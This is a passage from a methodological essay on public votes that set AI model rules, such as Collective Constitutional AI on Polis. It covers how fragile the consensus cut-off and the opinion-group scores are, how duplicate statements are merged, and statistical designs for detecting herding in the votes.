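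A stricter alternative scores each rule by its support in the group that favours it least. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) used this method but notes that it also ignores group size and lets one group determine the score. The paper proposes an adjustable formula that can give more weight to larger groups or to those less supportive of the rule, but does not settle which setting is right.

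Other methods are designed to represent everyone rather than to find consensus. Under a standard called justified representation, if a list has 75 places and 1,002 people vote, any 14 people who all support the same statement must include at least one who supports something on the list. Almost any list of popular rules would pass, since few people reject all 75. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, tested stricter versions against other methods on data from Remesh. No method was best on every measure, but their own, which balances representation and avoids near-duplicates, offered the best compromise between representation and diversity for lists of about one to five opinions.

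Gelauff cites a randomised trial in which people felt better represented by a summary from a method of this kind than by one from Polis. That is a good reason to use such methods to report what the public thinks. They are less attractive for training a single model, because they could give two groups rules that contradict each other.

### The cut-off of 0.723

Collective Constitutional AI had two opinion groups, and a statement needed a score of about 0.723 to reach the final list.

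| Estimated agreement in each group | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 0.706 | Dropped |
| 85% | 0.7225 | Almost exactly on the line |
| 86% | 0.740 | Kept |

A shift of two percentage points in each group can therefore decide whether a rule enters the constitution. The average statement received 139 votes. If these split in proportion to the published group sizes, about 90 came from the larger group and 49 from the smaller. A two-point shift would then mean about three people changing their votes, two in the larger group and one in the smaller.

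Those group sizes include 92 people too many. Huang and colleagues explain in their announcement of the results that the chart shows the data before they removed invalid participants, which probably accounts for the difference.

The published summaries allow a rough estimate of how many statements narrowly missed the cut-off of 0.723. The median score was 0.70, so about 137 of the 275 statements scored higher than that. According to the team's table, roughly 72 statements were merged into 34 principles. If each of the other 41 principles came from a single statement, about 113 statements passed. That leaves up to about 25 statements between 0.70 and the cut-off, each of which would have passed with about 1.4 points more agreement in both groups.

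This estimate could be off by several statements, because the median is rounded and the table may omit some duplicates that passed. Rescoring the published votes would give an exact count, but a couple of dozen near misses is a lot for a list of 75 principles. Some statements must also have passed narrowly. If the 113 that passed were spread evenly between the cut-off and the top score of 0.96, about 11 of them would be as close to the cut-off as the near misses are.

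### Why the list stopped at 95 ideas

Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, then went down the ranking of public statements until they had 95 ideas from those too. They expected training to be more likely to work if the two constitutions were similar in length and density. Matching them also made the two trained models easier to compare. The cut-off was not based on any view about how much support a rule should have.

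That is a good reason for an experiment, but it means the length of the company's document determined how many of the public's rules made the list. If Anthropic's constitution had contained 120 ideas, the same votes would have produced a longer list.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there was no true reference point and mention alternatives, such as matching the number of principles in the company's constitution (58). The public's list would then have had 17 fewer principles, and the borderline cases would instead have been rules with scores somewhat above 0.723.

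Another option was to keep all the statements and have training use the higher-scoring ones more often. If the chance of being used were proportional to the score, a statement at 0.740 would be used about 5 percent more often than one at 0.706, instead of being kept while the other was dropped. A few influenced votes would then have only a small effect. But unpopular statements would stay in. Given the average score of 0.64, the statements that the team dropped would probably have made up about half of all uses. They include both the rule that puts the common good above individual rights and the rule that puts individual liberty first. Squaring the scores, or leaving out everything below 0.5, would reduce this problem without making a cutoff matter as much as the team's did.

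### Opinion groups that depend on the process

The groups in the formula also depend partly on the software. Polis places participants on its two-dimensional map, tries dividing them into two, three, four and five groups, and picks the number that gives the clearest separation. It can't put everyone in a single group, so it divides even a public that largely agrees.

Polis repeats this calculation as votes come in, each time starting from the previous result. To keep the display stable, it accepts a new number of groups only after that number has come out best four times in a row. The final groups can therefore depend on the order in which the votes arrived.

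Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes, without the earlier states. In 70 of 112 conversations, the result matched the number Polis had reported. It was higher in 33 and lower in 9. Gelauff does not claim that the new numbers are more correct, and the groups may contain different people even where the numbers match. The exported data isn't enough to reproduce the original groups.

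This matters because every additional group adds another number below 1 to the multiplication.

| Number of groups | Score of a rule with 86% agreement in every group | Agreement needed in every group to score 0.723 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.740 | 85.0% |
| 3 | 0.636 | 89.8% |
| 4 | 0.547 | 92.2% |
| 5 | 0.470 | 93.7% |

A score from one vote therefore can't serve as the standard for another. In Collective Constitutional AI, extra groups could have changed the order of the list but would not have emptied it, because the team would have kept going until it reached 95 ideas. Suppose a rule has 86 percent support in each of two groups, and its opponents in one group belong to a fifth of that group that votes alike. If the software splits off that fifth, the rule might have 100 percent support in the larger part and 30 percent in the smaller. Its score would then fall from 0.74 to 0.26, far below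 that of a rule with even support across the groups.

Gelauff advises conveners to run their own grouping after the vote closes. They could also fix the groups in advance, as in the project OpenAI funded. There, every guideline from US participants had more than 72 percent support among each of Democrats, Independents and Republicans. Fixed groups don't change with the order of the votes or with what people saw on the screen. But the convener has to decide which divisions matter, and views on AI may not follow party lines. The choice of formula matters too, since a guideline with 72 percent support in each of three groups would have a group-aware score of only 0.37.

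### Duplicates

Two versions of the same rule can divide the available support even when people can support as many rules as they like, though they don't compete for votes the way two similar candidates do. At The SU, two near-identical proposals with eight up-votes each would both have missed the threshold of 10. In a wiki survey, duplicates share exposure, so each gets fewer votes and a less reliable score.

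Duplicates can also help an idea. If each version has a 30 percent chance of passing the cut-off, there is a 66 percent chance that at least one of three independent versions passes. If several pass, training will use the idea more often than other ideas.

Huang and colleagues merged similar statements to avoid this, reducing ten statements about objectivity to four principles. The team was unsure about merging them, because keeping duplicates might have reflected majority opinion better. That argument is weaker for a shared pool of statements, where counting duplicates as extra support could reward copying.

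Merging statements also has a drawback, because nobody voted on the combined wording. Three statements about racism, sexism and discrimination became one principle covering all of them. Someone who agreed with one of the three had not necessarily agreed with the others. A short final vote on the merged text would show whether participants support it.

Software can look for duplicates by checking whether the same people approve of two statements, as Hafid and colleagues do. But when most rules are popular, unrelated rules can look like duplicates. If 95 percent of people support a rule on privacy and 95 percent support one on politeness, at least 90 percent support both.

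### Reporting near-ties

A convener should publish each score with an interval around it. For a statement at the 0.723 cut-off with an average number of votes, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.83. The median statement, at 0.70, is well inside that range, so the votes can't reliably separate a large part of the pool from the cut-off.

The interval should also reflect uncertainty about the groups. The convener could draw a new set of 1,002 participants at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, then recalculate the groups, the scores and the list. After 1,000 runs, the convener can report how often each rule made the list. A rule that made it in 98 percent of runs is fairly safe, while one that made it in 55 percent could easily have been left out. Merging statements by hand in every run would be impractical, so the convener would have to keep the duplicates or decide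 which statements to merge before the first run.

The published list can then mark some rules as undecided, between those that clearly passed and those that clearly failed. The convener might count a rule as undecided if it made the list in 10 to 90 percent of the runs. The convener should choose these limits, and announce what will happen to the undecided rules, before seeing any results. Otherwise it could keep the undecided rules it likes and drop the rest.

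The best use of the band is to choose rules for a second vote with hidden totals. If 1,000 people each voted on 30 of 60 undecided rules, each rule would get about 500 new votes. The interval for a rule at the line would shrink from about 0.11 on either side to about 0.06. Some rules would still be too close to call, and the convener could list them as such.

Huang and colleagues recommend testing how much such results depend on the researchers' choices. For a public list of AI rules, this could mean publishing the versions that would result from a different cut-off, a different number of groups or unmerged duplicates. A rule that appears in every version doesn't depend on any one of those choices.

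None of these calculations can detect herding, because they treat each participant's votes as independent. If people copied one another, the intervals are too narrow and the scores may be off in the same direction in every run.

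## Testing a vote for herding

No method of counting the votes can show whether participants copied one another, because that is a question about cause. To find out, a convener has to set up a comparison before voting opens, while an outside reviewer who arrives later has to find one that arose by chance or from the way the software worked.

### Why ordinary vote data can't settle it

Suppose 70 percent of the first 100 voters agree with the essay rule, and so do 70 percent of the next 200. The later voters may have followed the earlier ones, or 70 percent of the public may simply support the rule.

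Herding can be impossible to detect from one record of votes, however long it is. Suppose a page starts with one planted "Agree" and one planted "Disagree", and every voter copies a randomly chosen earlier vote, a process called a Pólya urn. Nobody expresses an opinion, yet the votes look exactly like those of independent people whose true support was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. No test on that record can tell the two apart. Repeating the vote could, because copied votes would probably settle at a different level of support the second time.

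Knowing who is friends with whom doesn't solve the problem either. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, list reasons why Ian might jump off a bridge if his friend Joey did. Joey may have inspired him, they may have become friends because both seek thrills, or the bridge may be collapsing under them. Similarly, Joey's vote on an AI rule could predict Ian's even if neither mentioned it, because friends tend to be alike. Shalizi and Thomas prove that adjusting for both people's earlier votes doesn't remove this link. Researchers would need to measure every shared trait that affects the votes, or every one that affects the friendships.

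The influence of a running total, which reflects a whole group rather than one friend, is no easier to measure. Shalizi and Thomas cite a 1993 result by Charles Manski, who showed that, without strong assumptions, researchers generally can't use data on people's behaviour to measure how much those people respond to their group's average.

Friends may vote alike without influencing each other, because people often choose friends with similar politics. *Distinguishing between Personal Preferences and Social Influence in Online Activity Feeds* (2016) warns that similar tastes can make influence look larger than it is. *Modeling peer and external influence in online social networks* (2016) describes a voting application on which, for most users, at least 80 percent of their friends voted as they did. The paper takes this as a sign of strong peer influence, though it also looks for other evidence.

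Imitation can also be mistaken for the effect of a trait. In simulations, Shalizi and Thomas found that when people imitate others like them, a trait can become correlated with a choice it doesn't affect. If teachers mostly copied other teachers, they could end up with a distinctive position on system prompts that has nothing to do with teaching.

### Showing totals to a random half

The strongest test is to have the software randomly assign each person, on first opening the page, to see vote totals or not. The two halves then have the same mix of opinions, apart from small chance differences, so any larger difference between their votes must come from the totals.

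The convener can show one half of the voters either that half's own running total or the total from the other half, which votes without seeing one. The second option is cleaner because the total is real and nobody who sees it can change it. If people see their own half's running total, each vote affects the next, and the whole half becomes a single run that chance in the early votes could have pushed either way. Showing the other half's total measures how people respond to a total, but not how their responses build on one another.

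The comparison should include everyone the software assigned, even those who passed or left early, because seeing a total can also change who votes. To measure herding across many rules, the convener should count how often people vote with the displayed majority. For people who weren't shown a total, the software can record the one it would have displayed. Counting "Agree" votes could hide herding, since a total might raise support for one rule and lower it for another.

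A similar test works for proposals. The convener can ask a random half of participants to propose a rule before reading any, and the other half after 30 votes. If the software picks statements evenly at random, raters can also judge whether a person's proposal is closer to the 30 statements that person read than to 30 others in the pool at the time. If people were thinking of the same rules independently, their proposals would resemble the unread statements just as often.

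### How many votes the test needs

If 85 percent of people agree with a rule when they see no total, detecting a rise to 90 percent among people who do see one takes about 680 votes in each of the two randomly assigned halves. This assumes the usual 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the power of the test) and 5 percent chance of a false alarm if the total has no effect.

The formula for the number of votes in each arm is

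*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates of agreement and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm rate.

| Agreement without a total | Agreement with a total | Votes needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 90% | About 680 |
| 85% | 87% | About 4,700 |
| 60% | 65% | About 1,470 |

Collective Constitutional AI averaged at most about 139 votes per statement, or roughly 70 in each arm if the team had split them into two. A test that small would detect a rise in agreement from 85 to 90 percent about one time in seven. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect, seeing the vote total would have to raise agreement from 85 to about 98 percent. Even if all 1,002 participants had voted on the rule, the chance of detecting the five-point rise would have been about two in three. The second row of the table is more worrying,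 because a two-point shift in each opinion group was enough to carry a statement over the cut-off.

With 70 votes in each arm and 85 percent agreement, the difference between arms is uncertain by about 12 points either way, so a result of "no significant difference" on one rule means very little. Testing all 275 statements separately would produce about 14 apparent effects by chance alone.

The solution is to pool the votes and estimate one average effect. Splitting all 38,252 votes gives about 19,000 in each arm, which would be enough to detect a change of about one percentage point if every vote were independent.

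One person's votes aren't independent of each other, because some people agree with nearly everything. In Gelauff's data, a quarter of participants agreed with fewer than 47 percent of the statements they voted on, and another quarter with more than 78 percent. Some of that spread comes from differences between conversations and from people who cast only a few votes, but much of it probably comes from some people being more inclined to agree. If a few habitual agreers land in the same arm of the experiment, each adds dozens of votes to it.

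The formula for people who share errors also works for multiple votes by one person. The analyst divides the number of votes by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is now the number of votes per person and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two votes by the same person. With 38 votes each and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 4.7. The 38,252 votes carry about as much information as 8,100 independent votes, and the smallest change the test can reliably detect rises from one point to a little over two. An analyst who ignored the correlation would get a false alarm in more than a third of tests without herding, instead of 5 percent.

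The simplest safeguard is to calculate one figure per person, such as the share of their votes that match the majority, and compare people rather than votes. Another is to resample people at random when calculating the uncertainty, keeping each person's votes together. Gelauff resamples whole conversations in the same way, because participants in the same conversation have a lot in common.

The convener can also show each person totals on a random half of the statements. Comparing each person's votes with and without totals largely cancels out their general tendency to agree, so the smallest detectable change falls back to about one point. But people learn from the totals what the crowd likes, which may affect their votes on the other statements. The test would then understate the influence.

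Pooling votes across rules shows whether totals influenced voting in general, but it can't show that influence put the essay rule on the final list. Showing that would still require hundreds or thousands of votes on that rule.

### Comparing parallel groups

Parallel groups can reveal an early lead that arose by chance and then grew, which the previous test misses. The experiments with songs and party positions found large differences between groups of similar people. A convener can likewise check whether groups differ more than chance would explain.

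Suppose five groups each cast 100 votes on the essay rule, and agreement is 45, 52, 61, 68 and 74 percent, an average of 60 percent. If everyone had voted independently, a group's result would typically be about 5 points from that average, and differences this large would occur less than one time in 7,000, so something inside the groups must have made their results differ.

If every group could see its own totals, the fact that groups drifted apart doesn't prove that the totals caused it. Groups that also add their own statements can drift apart because their members read different statements. The convener therefore needs some groups with hidden totals. There must be several groups of each kind, because members of a group with visible totals influence one another, so the whole group counts as one observation. With three groups of each kind, there are only 20 ways to divide the six. Even the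 most extreme result in either direction would arise by chance 10 percent of the time, so no result could be significant at the 5 percent level. With four of each kind, the figure falls to about 3 percent.

### Comparing early and late votes

A convener with only one group can still randomise the order in which people take part by shuffling the invitation list and sending invitations in batches. The first voters are then the same kind of people as the last, so if agreement drifts as the totals grow, the change can't come from different people arriving. This test is weaker than the previous ones because the change could still come from a news story about cheating or from new statements in the pool.

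The check is also easy to misread. Suppose many rules each have 60 percent true support, and a reviewer picks out those where at least 8 of the first 10 voters agreed. Agreement among those early voters will average 83 percent because of how the reviewer chose the rules. Without herding, later voters on the same rules will agree 60 percent of the time. If herding raises that to 66 percent, the reviewer still sees a steep fall from 83 and may conclude that nobody followed the early votes. The reviewer needs to compare later votes with how those voters would have voted without seeing the totals, and a single group doesn't provide that comparison.

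Showing each person the statements in random order allows a different check. Some people meet the essay rule early and others late, so a difference in their votes must come from what the later group did before reaching it, which could be getting bored as well as reading other people's statements. Polis's weighted routing spoils this check because it tends to show popular statements first. Conversations from the months when a bug made routing roughly even might be suitable.

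### Asking some people in private

When people vote in public, such as by raising their hands, the convener can ask a random sample of all the voters to vote again in private. Suppose 100 people do so, and ten switch from agreeing with a rule to disagreeing, while two switch the other way. If people switched only out of ordinary inconsistency, switches in each direction would be about equally common, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur only about 4 percent of the time.

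This also gives the convener a simple correction that doesn't require knowing who influenced whom. Public agreement was eight points too high among the 100, so the estimate for everyone falls from 70 to 62 percent, give or take about 7 points. Using the 100 private votes alone would leave an uncertainty of nearly 10 points.

The timing of the private ballot determines what it can detect. If people fill it in after the public vote, differences between the two can reveal only the pressure to fit in. If they fill it in beforehand, the differences also reflect what they inferred from others' votes and learned from any discussion in between. Online voters already vote alone, so a private vote is useful for them only if they cast it before any total appears.

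### Correcting public votes with a map of influence

*Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (Adachi, Chau and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious correction. It uses many cheap public votes and a few expensive private ones, such as one-to-one interviews, to try to find the option a group would choose without social influence.

In their model, each person has a numerical private preference for every option. The preference a person shows in public is a weighted average of everybody's private preferences, with weights that add up to 1. The equation is *v* = *Au*, where *u* lists the private preferences, *v* lists the public ones and *A* is the table of weights. In their two-person example, the influencer puts a weight of 0.9 on their own preference and 0.1 on the follower's, while the follower puts 0.6 on the influencer's preference and 0.4 on their own.

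Suppose the influencer privately rates the essay rule at 1 and the follower rates it at −1. In public, the influencer gives a rating of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, and the follower gives a rating of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2. The follower appears mildly in favour of a rule they oppose. Anyone who knows the weights can calculate the private ratings from the public ones.

Adachi and colleagues prove that public preferences alone aren't enough. Unless everyone already has the same favourite, no way of adding up the public preferences will pick the right option under every possible pattern of influence. Their method therefore learns the weights from cases where it has both kinds of vote. In each round:

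1. The software picks an option that might be the best and asks everyone to compare it publicly with the previous one.
2. If it is still too uncertain about people's preferences between the two, it also asks for private votes on the same pair.
3. It updates its estimates of the weights and the private preferences, then starts the next round.

As the estimates improve, the software requests private votes less often. This is based on the theory that weights are easier to learn than preferences. In the worst case, halving the error takes about four times as many private votes for the weights and about 16 times as many for the preferences.

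The method did well in ten tests, including choosing an office temperature and a hotel. It consistently beat simpler versions of itself, and only a version that already knew the weights needed fewer private votes. But each test used a handful of simulated voters whose preferences came from formulas, and the researchers set the weights in advance. The results show that the method works when its model of influence is right, but a convener wouldn't know whether it is.

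There are several situations in which the correction fails or offers no guarantee:

- **Everyone wants the same thing.** If all private preferences are identical, any set of weights produces the same public votes, so the software can't learn the weights. Most rules in Collective Constitutional AI were popular, which would have made learning them difficult.
- **People follow the majority.** The model assumes that Dana gives each person the same weight on every rule. If she follows whichever side is ahead, her weights change from rule to rule. Adachi and colleagues discuss extending the method to this kind of peer pressure but have no proven guarantee for it. A visible running total would create exactly this situation.
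- **Public preferences are nearly identical.** Running the calculation backwards magnifies errors. In the two-person example, an error of 0.1 in the follower's public preference becomes an error of 0.3 in the private one. Adachi and colleagues say that the magnification can't exceed the number of voters, but here it is about three with two voters, so that limit is wrong. If two people have almost the same weights, there is no limit at all.
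- **The influence was useful.** If a teacher's story corrected Dana's prediction about essays, the method would remove the correction. Adachi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest treating the later votes as the true ones when discussion clears up misunderstandings. The convener has to decide which case applies, since the votes can't show it.

With 1,002 voters, the table also has about a million separate weights, far too many to estimate from 38,252 votes. The simple eight-point correction is much more practical for a large online vote. The full method might suit a small committee that meets often, if its members are willing to give private interviews.

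### Using luck in old data

A reviewer who starts work after the vote may still find that luck gave some items more early votes than others. Economists call such a source of luck an instrumental variable. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) used instrumental variables to study about 1.9 million answers from three Stack Exchange sites, where people answer questions and vote on the answers.

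A good answer attracts votes early and keeps attracting them, so a link between early and late votes doesn't prove that the early votes influenced the later ones. Dev and colleagues looked for something that affects early votes but has nothing to do with quality, and chose how soon someone posted the answer and whether it came first, second or later. Answers that appear sooner have more time to collect early votes.

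As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose first answers average 6 early votes and 11 later ones, while second answers average 4 and 10. If timing affects later votes only through early votes, 2 extra early votes led to 1 extra later vote, or half a later vote for each early one. An ordinary comparison might find that answers with 2 extra early votes get 2 extra later ones, but that difference would reflect the quality of the answers as well as the influence of early votes.

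The argument depends on three conditions. Timing must be related to early votes, which anyone can check in the data. Timing must affect later votes only through early votes, and there must be no other factor that affects both timing and later votes. No data can confirm the last two conditions, so the researcher has to argue for them.

Dev and colleagues found that ordinary regression overstated the influence of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 and understated the effect of an answer's position on the page by a factor of up to 1.9. Votes and position are hard to separate because Stack Exchange sorts answers by votes. The findings are a useful warning about studies that relied on ordinary regression, but the exact factors depend on the choice of instrument. Experts may answer faster, and Dev and colleagues adjusted for this with a measure of reputation that they admit is imperfect. Timing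 could also affect quality because someone who answers later can read the earlier answers and improve on them.

For votes on AI rules, the generosity of a rule's first voters would be a better instrument than timing, which is a poor one because people who vote late may hold different opinions. If the software picks statements at random, it is luck whether the essay rule first reaches people who agree with almost everything or people who are hard to please. A reviewer can judge their generosity from their votes on other rules. If rules with generous first voters also do better among later voters who could see the total, the early votes probably influenced the later ones. The effect would be small and the test would need many rules, but otherwise it requires only good records.

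Shalizi and Thomas describe another useful check, measuring the apparent influence of someone who couldn't have had any. A reviewer could run the same analysis on a vote with hidden totals. If herding appears there too, the method is measuring something other than herding.

### Slow votes and other misleading signs

Gelauff found that people took 10.1 percent longer to vote when they disagreed with the majority (95 percent interval 9.3 to 11.1 percent), after adjusting for the statement's length and how controversial it was. The pattern appeared in 153 of 155 conversations. The delay alone does not show that people hesitated because they were about to go against the crowd, though that explanation makes response times look like a quick test for herding.

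But the Polis voting card doesn't show how others voted, so most participants couldn't have known they were in the minority unless they looked up the results elsewhere on the page. An unusual opinion may take longer to form. Most statements are popular, so the minority vote is also usually a "Disagree", and people who have just clicked "Agree" several times in a row may need a moment to switch.

The delay is small as well. A typical first visit takes 8 or 9 seconds per vote, so a 10 percent delay is less than a second. About 25 percent of minority votes took longer than ten seconds, compared with 18 percent of majority votes, and the difference disappeared by one minute. This fits a brief hesitation better than a struggle over whether to conform.

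Response times could still help in an experiment. If the delay is much larger for people who see the totals than for people who don't, that is evidence that the totals affected them, but it wouldn't show which way they voted as a result.

### Records to keep and publish

Most of these tests need records that Polis exports leave out, such as what each participant saw and when moderators approved or rejected a statement. Gelauff had to use the first vote by someone other than a statement's author to estimate when the statement became visible. Exports include at most the final settings, so a convener could turn a setting on for a day and off again without the export showing it.

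| Record | What a reviewer can test with it |
|---|---|
| Each person's randomly assigned arm or group | Whether totals or other people's statements changed votes |
| Every statement shown, with its time and position, including those left unanswered | Uneven exposure, order effects, and whether totals made people skip statements |
| The chance that the software would pick that statement | Corrections for uneven exposure, and whether a rule's first voters were a matter of luck |
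| The total or map on the screen at each vote, or the total hidden from that person | Whether people voted with the majority more often when they could see it |
| When each statement arrived, when moderators admitted or rejected it, and any changes to its wording | Whether late statements lost votes, and whether proposals copied earlier ones |
| When each person received an invitation | Whether early and late voters were the same kind of people |
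| Private votes, linked to the same person's public votes | How far public results differ from private opinion |
| A dated log of settings and the exact software version | Whether results changed when the page or the routing did |

The times matter because they show the order of events. Without that order, separating influence from similarity is even harder and takes strong assumptions, as *Homophily-adjusted social influence estimation* (2024) points out. The software version matters because the documentation may be wrong, as it was while the routing bug lasted.

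Huang and colleagues published their votes and the notebook they used to build the public's constitution, so anyone can recalculate the list. Most conveners publish less. But they describe no random comparison, so Huang and colleagues have argued, but not tested, that the seed statements made no material difference.

Detailed records can also identify people. In a class of 30, someone who knows when a friend voted could find that friend's row in the data and read every answer. The convener can publish the order of events without the exact times and let outside reviewers see the full log under a confidentiality agreement. It should publish its planned tests before voting opens, including the smallest effect each one could detect. Otherwise it could try several tests and report only those that found no herding.
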